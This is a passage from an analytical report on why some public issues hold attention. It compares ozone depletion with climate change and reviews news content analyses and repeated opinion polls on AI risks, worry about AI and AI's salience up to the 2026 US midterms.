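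In an October 2026 poll of 2,527 registered American voters, 46% put inflation among their top three issues, while 13% chose the national debt and government spending. The federal deficit that year was about $2 trillion, and net interest on the debt cost more than national defense, according to Rowland (2026), in *Poll*. Karlyn Bowman, who studies public opinion at the American Enterprise Institute, said voters ranked the issues so differently because everyone feels prices immediately, while debt is more abstract.

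Changes over the year partly support her. The share choosing inflation rose from 41% in August to 46% in October, although the latest published inflation rate was 3.4% both times. But gasoline cost 34% more in September than a year earlier. Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School Poll, pointed out that people buy gasoline and groceries at least weekly, so they notice those prices more than rent or insurance. The share choosing the debt was 14% in March and August and 13% in October, with little difference between the parties.

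Franklin also gave a reason unrelated to simplicity, which was that neither the president nor Congress was leading on the debt. Politicians have made the debt prominent before, as Ross Perot did in his 1992 presidential campaign. The poll can't show which reason matters more. Its respondents also came from an opt-in panel and were offered a list of 21 issues, so it doesn't show how many people would have named either issue unprompted.

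### What experts do for an issue

When an issue's harm isn't immediate, someone has to show that it exists. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas described how experts come to play this role. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence and policy goals. This agreement distinguishes an epistemic community from a profession. Economists, for instance, share methods but often disagree about causes and remedies.

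Haas thought communities of experts mattered most when officials were uncertain. An official who doesn't know what a chemical does to the atmosphere, or what banning it would cost, will look for people who do. If those experts agree, they can influence how a government understands the problem and which remedies it considers. Some then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where they can keep influencing policy.

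Experts can do three separate things for an issue, and each has a different effect on how long it lasts:

- They can certify that a problem is real. This helps an issue get onto the agenda, but a warning is only news once.
- They can supply new findings. Each study or measurement gives reporters a reason to return to the subject, much as the succession of sub-issues did for AIDS.
- They can hold posts in institutions, which keeps official attention on the problem after the press has moved on.

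An open letter from a thousand scientists would do only the first. A laboratory that publishes measurements every year does the second, and a regulator with a permanent technical staff does the third.

The influence experts have also depends on how many other people are watching. The political scientist William Gormley sorted regulatory issues by salience and technical complexity, in *Regulatory Issue Networks in a Federal System* (1986). Each combination has its own typical participants:

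| | Low technical complexity | High technical complexity |
|---|---|---|
| High salience | Hearing room politics: politicians, citizens' groups and journalists argue in public | Operating room politics: politicians and senior officials act, with specialists advising them |
| Low salience | Street-level politics: inspectors and junior officials settle matters case by case | Board room politics: regulators and the regulated industry settle matters between themselves |

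When a technical issue loses public attention, specialists keep working on it and the rules may keep changing, but far fewer outsiders take part.

Business tends to do well on issues that most voters ignore. Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, sums up his research on corporate regulation as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He calls bargaining over these low-salience issues "quiet politics". According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of his argument, managers succeed there because they have the capacity to lobby and because legislators and reporters defer to their expertise. Lobbying and deference are connected, because a legislator who can't follow the details of takeover law has to rely on people who can, and companies employ many of them.

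Expert committees can strengthen this advantage. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper notes that firms appoint many of these committees' members and that some members are managers themselves. Few people outside the industry are likely to object when the issue is obscure. This is one way an industry can come to dominate its regulator. Danish trade unions have also used quiet politics.

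When an issue has the public's attention, simple arguments often defeat complicated ones. Swiss business groups were united against popular initiatives on immigration and executive pay, and lost both votes. They won another high-profile vote, on inheritance tax, with a simple message of their own. They called the proposed tax a killer of small and medium-sized firms, and the press repeated the phrase.

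### When expertise drives people away

Specialists can also make an issue harder to follow by using jargon. In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020), Hillary Shulman and colleagues had people read short passages about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting, written either with technical terms or in plain words. People who read the jargon reported less interest in science and were less likely to think they were good at it, even when the terms were defined. This gives a reason to expect that fewer people will follow an issue explained in jargon, but the study measured reactions straight after reading, so it does not show whether jargon makes public attention fade sooner.

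Disagreement among experts has a less predictable effect. If scientists contradict each other, people may decide that nobody knows the answer and stop listening. But a dispute can also keep an issue in the news, because reporters can return to it whenever either side produces something new.

News about climate change shows both effects. *Good press, bad press* (Howland, 2006) examined more than 1,000 articles on climate change and the ozone hole, published over 25 years by two news agencies and *The New York Times*. Howland found that uncertainty was a defining feature of the climate coverage and concluded that it weakened calls for action. He attributed the uncertainty to skilful industry lobbying, reporters' attempts to balance a confusing subject, and scientists who could not or would not put their work in context. Climate change stayed in the papers despite the argument, which moved over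 time from whether the science was sound to what governments should do. Open disagreement may therefore delay policy more than it reduces attention.

### The ozone hole and climate change

Ozone depletion and climate change are useful to compare because they are similar in many ways. In both cases, gases from everyday products and industry build up in the atmosphere for decades and threaten people everywhere, and no country can control them alone. Scientists publicly campaigned for action on both, and industries resisted. Yet governments quickly agreed on an effective treaty to protect the ozone layer, while they have struggled to agree on climate change.

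The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. At first people described the problem as gradual depletion. In the mid-1980s scientists found unexpectedly low ozone over Antarctica, and people began calling the problem the "ozone hole".

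In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argues that a public that knew little science understood something about the ozone hole, but not about climate change, because the image of a hole fit ideas people already had from popular culture. A hole lets in dangerous rays, as a damaged shield would, and The New American's *Ozone Hole Again in the News but Minus the Alarmism* quotes him comparing this to the shields on a starship. He calls the result a "hot crisis", in which people feel that a risk is immediate, concrete and relevant to their daily lives.

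Climate change had no equivalent image. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, found that scientists' warnings attracted little public attention until the American drought of summer 1988, an event that people could feel. As concern about the drought faded, people became less receptive to the warnings again.

The link to skin cancer, as well as the image of a hole in a shield, made ozone depletion easy to grasp. Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss* reports that Susan Solomon, one of the scientists who studied the hole, thought it mattered that people understood this link. Skin cancer is a personal threat, so it might have caused alarm even without that image.

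Other explanations have little to do with what the public understood. Grundmann (2018) points out in *Ozone and climate governance* that five chemical companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and that low-cost substitutes were becoming available. According to The New Republic's *What the Ozone Scare Can and Can't Teach Us*, the American producer DuPont had been researching alternatives for a decade because its patents were expiring. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from energy, transport, farming and housing in every country.

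*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) explains the 1987 Montreal Protocol and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol by their expected costs and benefits to the United States. American officials thought Montreal's benefits far exceeded its costs, and that the country would gain even by making the cuts alone. Prominent analyses of Kyoto suggested the opposite. Sunstein claims only that officials across the political spectrum saw Kyoto as a bad deal, not that those analyses were right.

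| | Ozone depletion | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Main image | A hole in a shield | Many, including floods, chimneys and polar bears |
| Producers | A few chemical companies | Most of the economy, in every country |
| Substitutes | Cheap and increasingly available | Often expensive |
| Scientific research | Grew mainly from the 1970s | Began in the 19th century, with regular measurements of carbon dioxide from 1958 |
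| Result by 2007 | Emissions of the chemicals down by more than 95% | Greenhouse gas emissions still rising |

The timing is also a reason not to give the ozone hole too much credit. The United States partially banned CFCs in spray cans in 1977, years before anyone spoke of a hole. American producers then complained that European competitors had an unfair advantage, which gave the American companies a reason to accept international controls. The hole may still have hastened the treaty.

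Costs and public understanding may still be linked. Downs thought people lost interest in a problem once they realised what solving it would cost them. Switching from spray deodorant to a roll-on cost consumers almost nothing, so supporters of the ozone treaty never had to ask the public for much.

The ozone case gives only limited support to the view that unified expertise drives policy. Grundmann attributes that view to Haas and others, and disputes it. Perhaps the most important report on long-term depletion, by the Ozone Trends Panel, came out in 1988, a year after countries had agreed the Montreal Protocol. Even then, the panel reported agreement that ozone was declining but not on the causes. Climate scientists had far more data and a large international assessment body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but did not have comparable success. Grundmann credits that body with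 helping to put climate change on the political agenda, however.

The comparison between ozone depletion and climate change may favor the more complex issue when it comes to how long attention lasts. Ungar wrote that climate change had never become a hot crisis, but Carvalho (2008), in *The challenges of communicating climate change*, pointed to its sustained coverage over the previous five years and its prominence in politics. Continuing research, repeated negotiations and the worsening problem helped keep climate change in the news, even without a single simple image. Ozone depletion needed less attention once governments had phased out most of the chemicals that caused it.

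People also linked the image of the hole to the wrong problem. Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* describes a popular belief that the hole causes climate change by letting in more solar radiation. In some versions, climate change causes the hole.

### Predictions for AI issues

If these ideas are right, how long an AI issue lasts should depend on how simple it is and how strongly experts support it. As with Downs's three traits, a researcher should classify each issue before knowing whether it lasted. An issue counts as simple if most people can say what outcome they want without learning how AI works. Expert support is strong if specialists broadly agree on the problem, keep producing findings and hold permanent posts devoted to it.

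| | Strong expert backing | Weak or divided expert backing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple issue | Returns to the news repeatedly, with high concern between peaks | Large spikes and high concern, but little agreement on a law |
| Technical issue | Little general news, but steady hearings, reports and budgets | Drops out of both the news and official business |

People need no training to understand why extinction would be bad, but experts openly disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Catastrophic risk should therefore produce more coverage and concern than legislation. Model evaluation is technical, so its durability should be more visible in the budgets and staff of evaluation bodies than in newspapers. If model evaluation kept a large share of general news for years without any accident or scandal, that would cast serious doubt on the simplicity explanation.

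Coverage of compute could test whether concrete subjects hold attention longer than abstract ones. People can see a data center, whereas a compute threshold is abstract. If concreteness helps, stories about data centers should hold attention longer than stories about thresholds, even though both concern the same chips.

While most people know about job loss from AI only through the news, public attention to it should rise and fall with coverage. If many people lose work to AI, or know someone who has, attention should stay high even in months when the press writes about something else.

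Surveys could also help settle whether issues become easier the longer they are debated. Cizmar used "don't know" answers as one measure of how hard people find an issue. If time makes issues easier, the share of people who answer "don't know" about compute or evaluation should fall over several years of debate, even if the questions remain just as technical. If simple issues merely last longer, that share should stay high for technical issues until they disappear from the polls.

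If Culpepper is right, AI companies should get more of what they ask for on technical rules when the public is paying little attention. Researchers could test this by comparing companies' written submissions with the final rules and checking whether the match is closer for rules written in months with little press coverage.

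## What news coverage of AI risk shows

To test those predictions, researchers need to know how much news coverage each AI risk received, and when. They measure this through content analysis, which means collecting articles by a fixed rule, sorting them into categories and comparing the totals. People used to do most of the sorting. Some researchers now use a language model, which allows much larger samples, but they then have to check how often its choice of category differs from a person's.

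### Before ChatGPT

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied three decades of *The New York Times* for their 2017 paper *Long-term trends in the public perception of artificial intelligence*. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) report that Fast and Horvitz found discussion of AI had become much more optimistic since 2010. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) notes that they also found growing concern about the control of AI. Optimism and worry can grow together if new interest in AI brings attention to several of its issues at once.

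Most studies from this period found that coverage was favourable, and some researchers thought the choice of sources was part of the reason. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study of the British press by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues, raised the concern that industry dominated the discussion while activists, academics and the public got less attention. A year later, Brennen's team reported that ten researchers took up 70% of the space that American and British media gave to AI scholars. People who sell a product tend to talk about what it does well, so relying on industry sources may have made the coverage more favourable.

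Dennis Nguyen and a colleague analysed 3,098 articles that four American and British outlets published over 11 years, and found that sentiment gradually became more negative during the 2010s, before chatbots arrived. One reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the articles. On Hilgartner and Bosk's account, reporters like him help an issue survive between dramatic events.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* in which AI was a central topic. The articles were published between July 2021 and June 2022, a period that ended five months before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded them. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. Nine in ten articles focused on the present. Most used the language of neither hype nor disappointment,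 but disappointment was more common than hype.

The most frequent complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. The other costs were less common:

| Cost mentioned | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Power, regulation and oversight | 27% |
| Bias, marginalisation and inequality | 25% |
| Surveillance or privacy | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 19% |
| Crime, war and security | 10% |
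| Fake news and deepfakes | 9% |
| Unforeseen or runaway risks | 9% |

Only five of the 208 articles mentioned fear of mass job losses, although that fear had been prominent in the 2010s. A few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. A reader of these newspapers in mid-2022 could easily have concluded that job loss had faded as an AI issue.

Tone depended heavily on who was quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, 71% were mainly favourable, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Activists appeared in just eight articles, seven of which stressed costs. *The Wall Street Journal*, which supplied almost half the sample, was the most favourable of the three newspapers. Without it, costs would have outweighed benefits by about 46% to 34%.

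Vicsek and colleagues also counted AI articles in the same newspapers from 2010 to 2024. There were few until 2015. The number then rose to a peak in 2019, fell, and surged in 2023. From Downs's cycle, we would expect only minor revivals after the first peak, but the second surge was much larger than the first.

### The year around ChatGPT's launch

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with coverage in the six months after. They used 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, though they call the increase tenfold in their abstract. The true rise may be smaller, because they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Some outlets had barely covered AI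 before the launch. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample came from the first six months.

To find language about danger, the researchers used frame semantics, which describes the situation a word evokes and the roles within it. In a headline about artists warning against AI-generated images, the word "warning" evokes the frame Warning, with the artists as Speaker and the images as part of the Topic. A program labelled 420,155 instances of such frames in 49,120 sentences about AI. The researchers then reviewed the frames that occurred at least 100 times and picked out 19 that concerned danger, such as Weapon, Theft and Being at risk.

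After the launch, the share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Based on the monthly averages, the number of articles with a danger frame rose from about 50 a month to 377, and the number without one rose from about 82 to 465.

The Warning frame grew fastest, nearly tripling from 0.08% to 0.23% of all frames. Part of this increase may be due to the open letters about AI risk from spring 2023 rather than to ChatGPT itself. The frame for catastrophes, which covers disasters of any kind, stayed at about 0.1%. The number of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, rose from 15 to 100, but they made up about 1.9% of the sample in both periods.

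A word such as "attack" can appear in a story about AI that stops attacks, so two of the researchers also read 400 sentences containing danger language, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. These percentages apply only to sentences that contained danger language, so they don't show what share of all AI news was negative.

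Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud. But the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. These sentences mention "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what might go wrong.

Cobb and Elder would expect an issue this vague to spread. An illustrator who fears for her income and a parent who distrusts chatbots can both worry about it, and editors can connect almost any new incident to it. "AI risk" could therefore stay in the news for years while particular risks come and go. This vagueness is a disadvantage for advocates, because a legislator who wants to act on an unspecified danger has no definite remedy to propose.

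### Which risks the press covers

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) separated the risks in more detail. They collected English-language articles that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used the language model GPT-4o to pick out and summarise the harms in each. Of 42,853 articles about AI, 16,312 reported at least one harm. These came from 157 outlets in 27 countries. The percentages below are shares of those 16,312 articles. They add up to more than 100% because an article could report several harms.

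| Risk category | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, financial instability, election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes, hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
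| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

Economic harms alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles, and deception and manipulation in 18.5%. Privacy and discrimination each had about 13%.

Economic worries were more prominent than we might have expected from the newspapers of 2021–22. Of all the AI articles in the later sample, 38% reported a harm and roughly 10% reported an economic one, whereas only 2% of the earlier elite newspaper articles mentioned mass job loss. The share that mentioned bias fell from 25% to about 5%. But the two samples have little in common apart from their subject. "Economic" is a much broader category than mass job loss, and the later sample includes articles that mention AI without being mainly about it. The comparison gives us reason to suspect that job loss became a prominent topic again, but doesn't prove it.

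Allaham and colleagues were surprised that cognitive and content-safety risks received so little coverage, given how badly they can hurt individuals. They were also perplexed by the lack of environmental coverage, since climate policy is so contentious. Existential risk was a small part of the coverage in every region, with the highest share in Europe and the Middle East (about 9%) and the lowest in Africa. Outlets on the political right devoted somewhat more of their coverage to it than those on the left (9.1% versus 6.8%) and less to environmental harm (0.7% versus 2.4%).

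Some of the regional differences come from very few articles. Right-leaning outlets in Oceania reported existential risk in 23.1% of their articles, the highest share in the study, and societal risks in 61.5%. Those percentages match 3 and 8 articles out of 13.

The same three researchers repeated the exercise for six countries, using different categories, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They again used GPT-4o, the same news database and the same dates, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. The sample was 12,385 articles that reported harms. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned four kinds of risk.

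| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

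A fifth category, failures and limitations of AI systems, appeared in about 20% of American and Israeli articles. Privacy was the second least covered category overall. Human-computer interaction, which includes over-reliance on AI and unsafe use of it, was the least covered, at 9.3%.

In the United States, right-leaning outlets mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles and discrimination in 36.1%, compared with 36.2% and 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. The two groups wrote about different kinds of discrimination, so the figures don't show that the right worries more about algorithmic bias as civil rights groups understand it. Right-leaning outlets complained that a Google system had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour and about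 a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Coverage of "discrimination" could hold steady for years even if one of these subjects completely replaced the other.

### Whether the tone changed

Coverage of AI in the technology press remained generally positive after ChatGPT's release, even though warnings tripled. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* covers 22,230 articles from ten outlets, including *Wired*, *The Verge* and TechCrunch, from 2006 to July 2024. A program estimated how positive, neutral or negative each article was. Positive language generally outweighed negative language, and both increased after 2022.

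The subjects of the articles help explain the positive tone. TechCrunch, which reports on start-ups and their investors, supplied more articles than any other outlet, and business and investment was the most frequent topic after ChatGPT's launch. News that a company has raised money usually reads as positive, regardless of the reporter's view of AI. Government and regulation also became one of the main topics, and negative language rose most steeply in those articles.

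The monthly figures are less convincing. In April 2024 articles were on average 67% positive, but by July they were more than half negative. Reporters are unlikely to have changed their minds about AI that quickly. The swing probably reflects the stories of those months, or weaknesses in the scoring program, which was trained on tweets.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examines AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. João Magalhães and Rik Smit argue that reporters did more than hype AI. All three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over the outcome. They also commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães and Smit call this kind of coverage "mediated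 technological drama".

A drama of this kind would fit Hilgartner and Bosk's theory well, because an unresolved struggle keeps producing new episodes. Magalhães is more critical and thinks journalists have served the interests of big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. In his view, they could have given more space to people who call for resisting AI.

His criticism resembles the older complaint that industry led the debate. Ryazanov and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT, as a commercial product, made the problem worse, because words for leaders rose from 0.6% to 1.1% of frames after its launch. But those words cover presidents and lawmakers as well as chief executives, and politicians were not promoting AI in the elite newspapers of 2021–22, where 63% of the articles that quoted them stressed its costs. The evidence that powerful people had a larger part in AI news is stronger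 than the evidence that companies did.

Together, these studies suggest that coverage of AI's risks grew without replacing favourable coverage. The older finding that coverage was mostly positive still holds for the technology press, but it was never true of every newspaper.

### How categories change the answer

The two studies by Allaham and colleagues show that how much coverage an issue appears to get depends heavily on how researchers group issues. In the 27-country study, environmental harm had its own category and came last, with 1.9%. The six-country study grouped it with job loss and inequality, and that combined category was the most covered in the United States. Someone who read only the six-country study might think that newspapers wrote a great deal about AI's use of energy and water.

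The two studies also categorize catastrophic risk differently. The 27-country study put existential risk at 6.7% in North America. The six-country study included it under failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that accounted for 20% in the United States. That category also includes chatbots with easily broken safeguards. Left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about problems of that kind, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction.

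Language models also make labelling errors. Before using GPT-4o for the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues compared its labels for 1,060 harms with those of two people. It scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. They therefore kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that the people had found. Even in some of those, only 60 to 65% of the cases it picked matched the human labels.

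Missed harms and wrong picks partly cancel out in the totals. Suppose 100 harms belong in a category, the model finds 80 of them, and 64% of its picks are correct. It will then put 80 ÷ 0.64 = 125 harms in the category, a quarter too many. An error of that size wouldn't change the finding that societal risks received far more coverage than environmental ones, but it could easily reverse the order of content safety (8.3%) and existential risk (7.2%). The six-country study is more reliable here, since GPT-4o scored 0.90 with that study's categories in a test on 300 harms.

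The researchers dropped six categories, including system failures, AI governance and the concentration of power, because GPT-4o could not sort stories into them reliably. Stories about model evaluation would probably fall under system failures or AI governance, so we can't infer from their absence in the results that the press ignored them.

### Readers and dates

A content analysis counts stories but doesn't measure who read them. Ryazanov and colleagues chose sites with heavy traffic, so many people probably saw at least some of the articles, but popular sites also carry stories that hardly anyone opens. They left out sites that require a subscription, including *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Because of paywalls and dead links, the researchers in the 27-country study could get the text of only 26% of the articles they had identified. Vicsek and colleagues studied only elite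 newspapers, which they consider influential with decision-makers. Officials may therefore read about different risks than most of the public does.

None of these samples is well suited to judging whether attention to a particular risk lasted. Both studies by Allaham and colleagues combine 34 months of news into one percentage for each risk, so a risk that filled the news for one month before an election could have the same percentage as one that appeared steadily over the whole period. Their samples also end in October 2024, while the three-year durability test for a risk whose coverage first peaked in spring 2023 would run until spring 2026. That test would require monthly counts that use the same categories throughout.

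## What repeated surveys show

Surveys can show whether readers became worried, which counts of articles can't, and several pollsters have now asked about AI often enough to show whether opinion changed. Their questions ask how worried people are about AI, how much it matters to their vote, or, in an open-ended format, what the country's most important problem is. In the autumn of 2026, about six in ten American voters thought AI put humanity's future at risk. Between 30% and 56% rated AI or data centers as important to their vote, depending on the poll, and about 1% of adults named technology as the country's top problem.

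### Worry about AI since 2021

The Pew Research Center has the longest regular American survey series on general unease about AI. It asks adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023, 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Almost all of the increase came in the eight months after ChatGPT's launch, and concern then stayed near the new level. Much of the increase seems to have come from people who had felt equally concerned and excited, whose share fell from 46% to 36% over the same eight months.

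Differences of a point or two in this series mean little. Pew surveyed its panel entirely online until June 2024 and has since interviewed some members by telephone (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the last two readings come from a slightly different method.

Fox News polls found that strong worry about AI kept growing after 2023. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried, up 7 points in two years. The December poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so if the earlier poll was about as large, a change of more than about 4 points is unlikely to be chance. Worry rose by 13 points among voters under 30 and among liberals, and by 11 among independents.

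The two series are compatible because they measure different things. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could go from fairly worried to very worried without changing their answer to Pew's question. Worry may have spread to more people in 2023 and then become stronger among those who already had it.

Polls about AI's threat to humanity are harder to compare because their wording and the populations surveyed vary. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports that 61% of adults in a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI could threaten civilization. Another 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, according to Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023). Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports a figure of 67% for a belief about loss of control. In October 2026, Reuters and Ipsos found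 that 62% of voters thought AI put humankind's future at risk, about the same as in August 2025. That month, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked adults specifically about extinction, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a far lower figure.

| Date | Who answered | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Adults | AI could threaten civilization | 61% |
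| August 2025 | Adults | AI will have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately can't control | 67% |
| October 2026 | Voters | AI puts humankind's future at risk | 62% |
| October 2026 | Adults | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

Much of the difference between these figures comes from the wording of the questions, so plotting them on one chart would misleadingly show concern rising, dipping and then collapsing within a month. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% can agree that AI "could" threaten civilization, but is unlikely to call extinction a high risk. A threat to humankind's future could also mean tyranny or permanent unemployment. In both May 2023 and October 2026, a clear majority was worried about humanity's future. The two polls can't show that this majority stayed the same size to within a point, because one covered all adults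 and the other only voters.

An international survey shows a similar jump followed by a plateau. Ipsos repeats its AI Monitor in about 30 countries, including the United States. In its early 2022 report, 39% of respondents said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2024. According to Ipsos (2026), the share who expected AI to change their daily lives profoundly in the next three to five years rose from 60% in 2022 to 66% in 2023, and was 66% again in the 2026 edition. By then, 54% said AI had already changed their lives that much. The set of countries differs from year to year, and online samples in poorer countries tend to over-represent urban, more educated people, so a small change in the average may reflect who took part.

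### What people name without a list

By the durability test set out earlier, worry about AI has lasted. It has stayed far above a quarter of its 2023 level. The same test can't be applied to the salience of AI, because salience has never had a peak. In Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem, the nearest category to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) gives the results for the first seven months of the year, which include the following:

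| Named as the most important problem, 2026 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cost of living or inflation | 11% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 15% | 14% | 11% |
| War in the Middle East | 1% | <0.5% | 5% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Fuel or oil prices | <0.5% | <0.5% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Unemployment or jobs | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Advancement of computers/technology | <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% | 1% | <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% |

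Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in July, so a result below 0.5% is equivalent to fewer than six people, and five or six more giving the same answer can raise it to 1%. The category stood at 1% in both December 2025 and April, so the April result is not a sign of growing salience (Gallup, 2026).

The war with Iran shows that a new problem can appear in the answers quickly. Almost nobody named war in the Middle East in February, but 8% did two months later. If AI had become a leading problem for even a small part of the public, the answers should have shown it within weeks.

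The July interviews ended on the 19th, before most of the summer's AI security incidents became public, so a later survey is more useful for judging their effect. In September, technology was at 1%, the same as the previous December. If the incidents made AI more salient, the change was too small to detect in a sample of this size.

Some answers about AI could also have been counted in other categories, such as "AI taking our jobs" under unemployment. But even if everyone in the unemployment category had meant AI, the combined share would have been no more than about 3% in any month from January to July.

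Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) includes an experiment that shows how much a list changes people's answers. Pew asked which one issue people most wanted to hear congressional candidates discuss. Roughly half of the 3,554 adults surveyed answered in their own words, and the rest chose from five issues or wrote in another. With the list, the economy rose from 27% to 47%, immigration from 7% to 14% and healthcare from 4% to 19%. The share who gave no answer or didn't know fell from 27% to 2%.

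AI was not on the list, and 2% of the people who answered in their own words named technology or AI. If being listed had raised AI's share as much as it raised healthcare's, AI would have reached nearly 10%. This is only an illustration, because healthcare has been on the agenda for decades and many people may have picked it out of habit. But it does suggest that AI's low salience is partly a matter of recall, and that more people would choose AI if a pollster mentioned it.

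### How important AI is on a list of issues

Pollsters asked about AI or data centers before the midterm elections on November 3, 2026. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, and registered voters rated it about as important as gun policy or the size of the federal government. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports results from two other polls, one by Gallup and one by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research organisation. The national exit poll also asked voters about "AI and data centers", which 23% called crucial and 33% a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that it was not the most crucial issue, and that about nine in ten voters called the cost of living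 at least a major factor.

| Poll, autumn 2026 | Who answered | Rating counted | Economy or cost of living | AI item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Adults | Among the most important issues | 84% (cost of living) | 35% (AI) |
| Pew | Registered voters | Very important | 84% (economy) | 44% (AI) |
| Gallup | Registered voters | Extremely important | 50% (economy) | 30% (data center construction) |
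| Exit poll | People who voted | Crucial or a major factor | About 90% (cost of living) | 56% (AI and data centers) |

The figures in the last column vary widely, mainly because the polls set different standards. More people will call an issue a major factor than extremely important. The comparison with economic issues is steadier, with the AI item scoring between about two-fifths and three-fifths as high as the economy or the cost of living in every poll. In Gallup's poll, the AI item was almost at the bottom. Climate change ranked last of the 11 issues with 29%, one point below data centers, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

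The exit poll has the highest figure for AI, but it is also the hardest to interpret because a single question covered both AI and data centers. Survey researchers call such a question double-barrelled. Suppose voters answer "crucial" if either subject is crucial to them, and that 10% consider only AI crucial, 8% only data centers and 5% both. The poll result would be 23%, though AI was crucial to only 15%. With a different split, the share of voters who consider AI crucial could be anywhere from zero to 23%.

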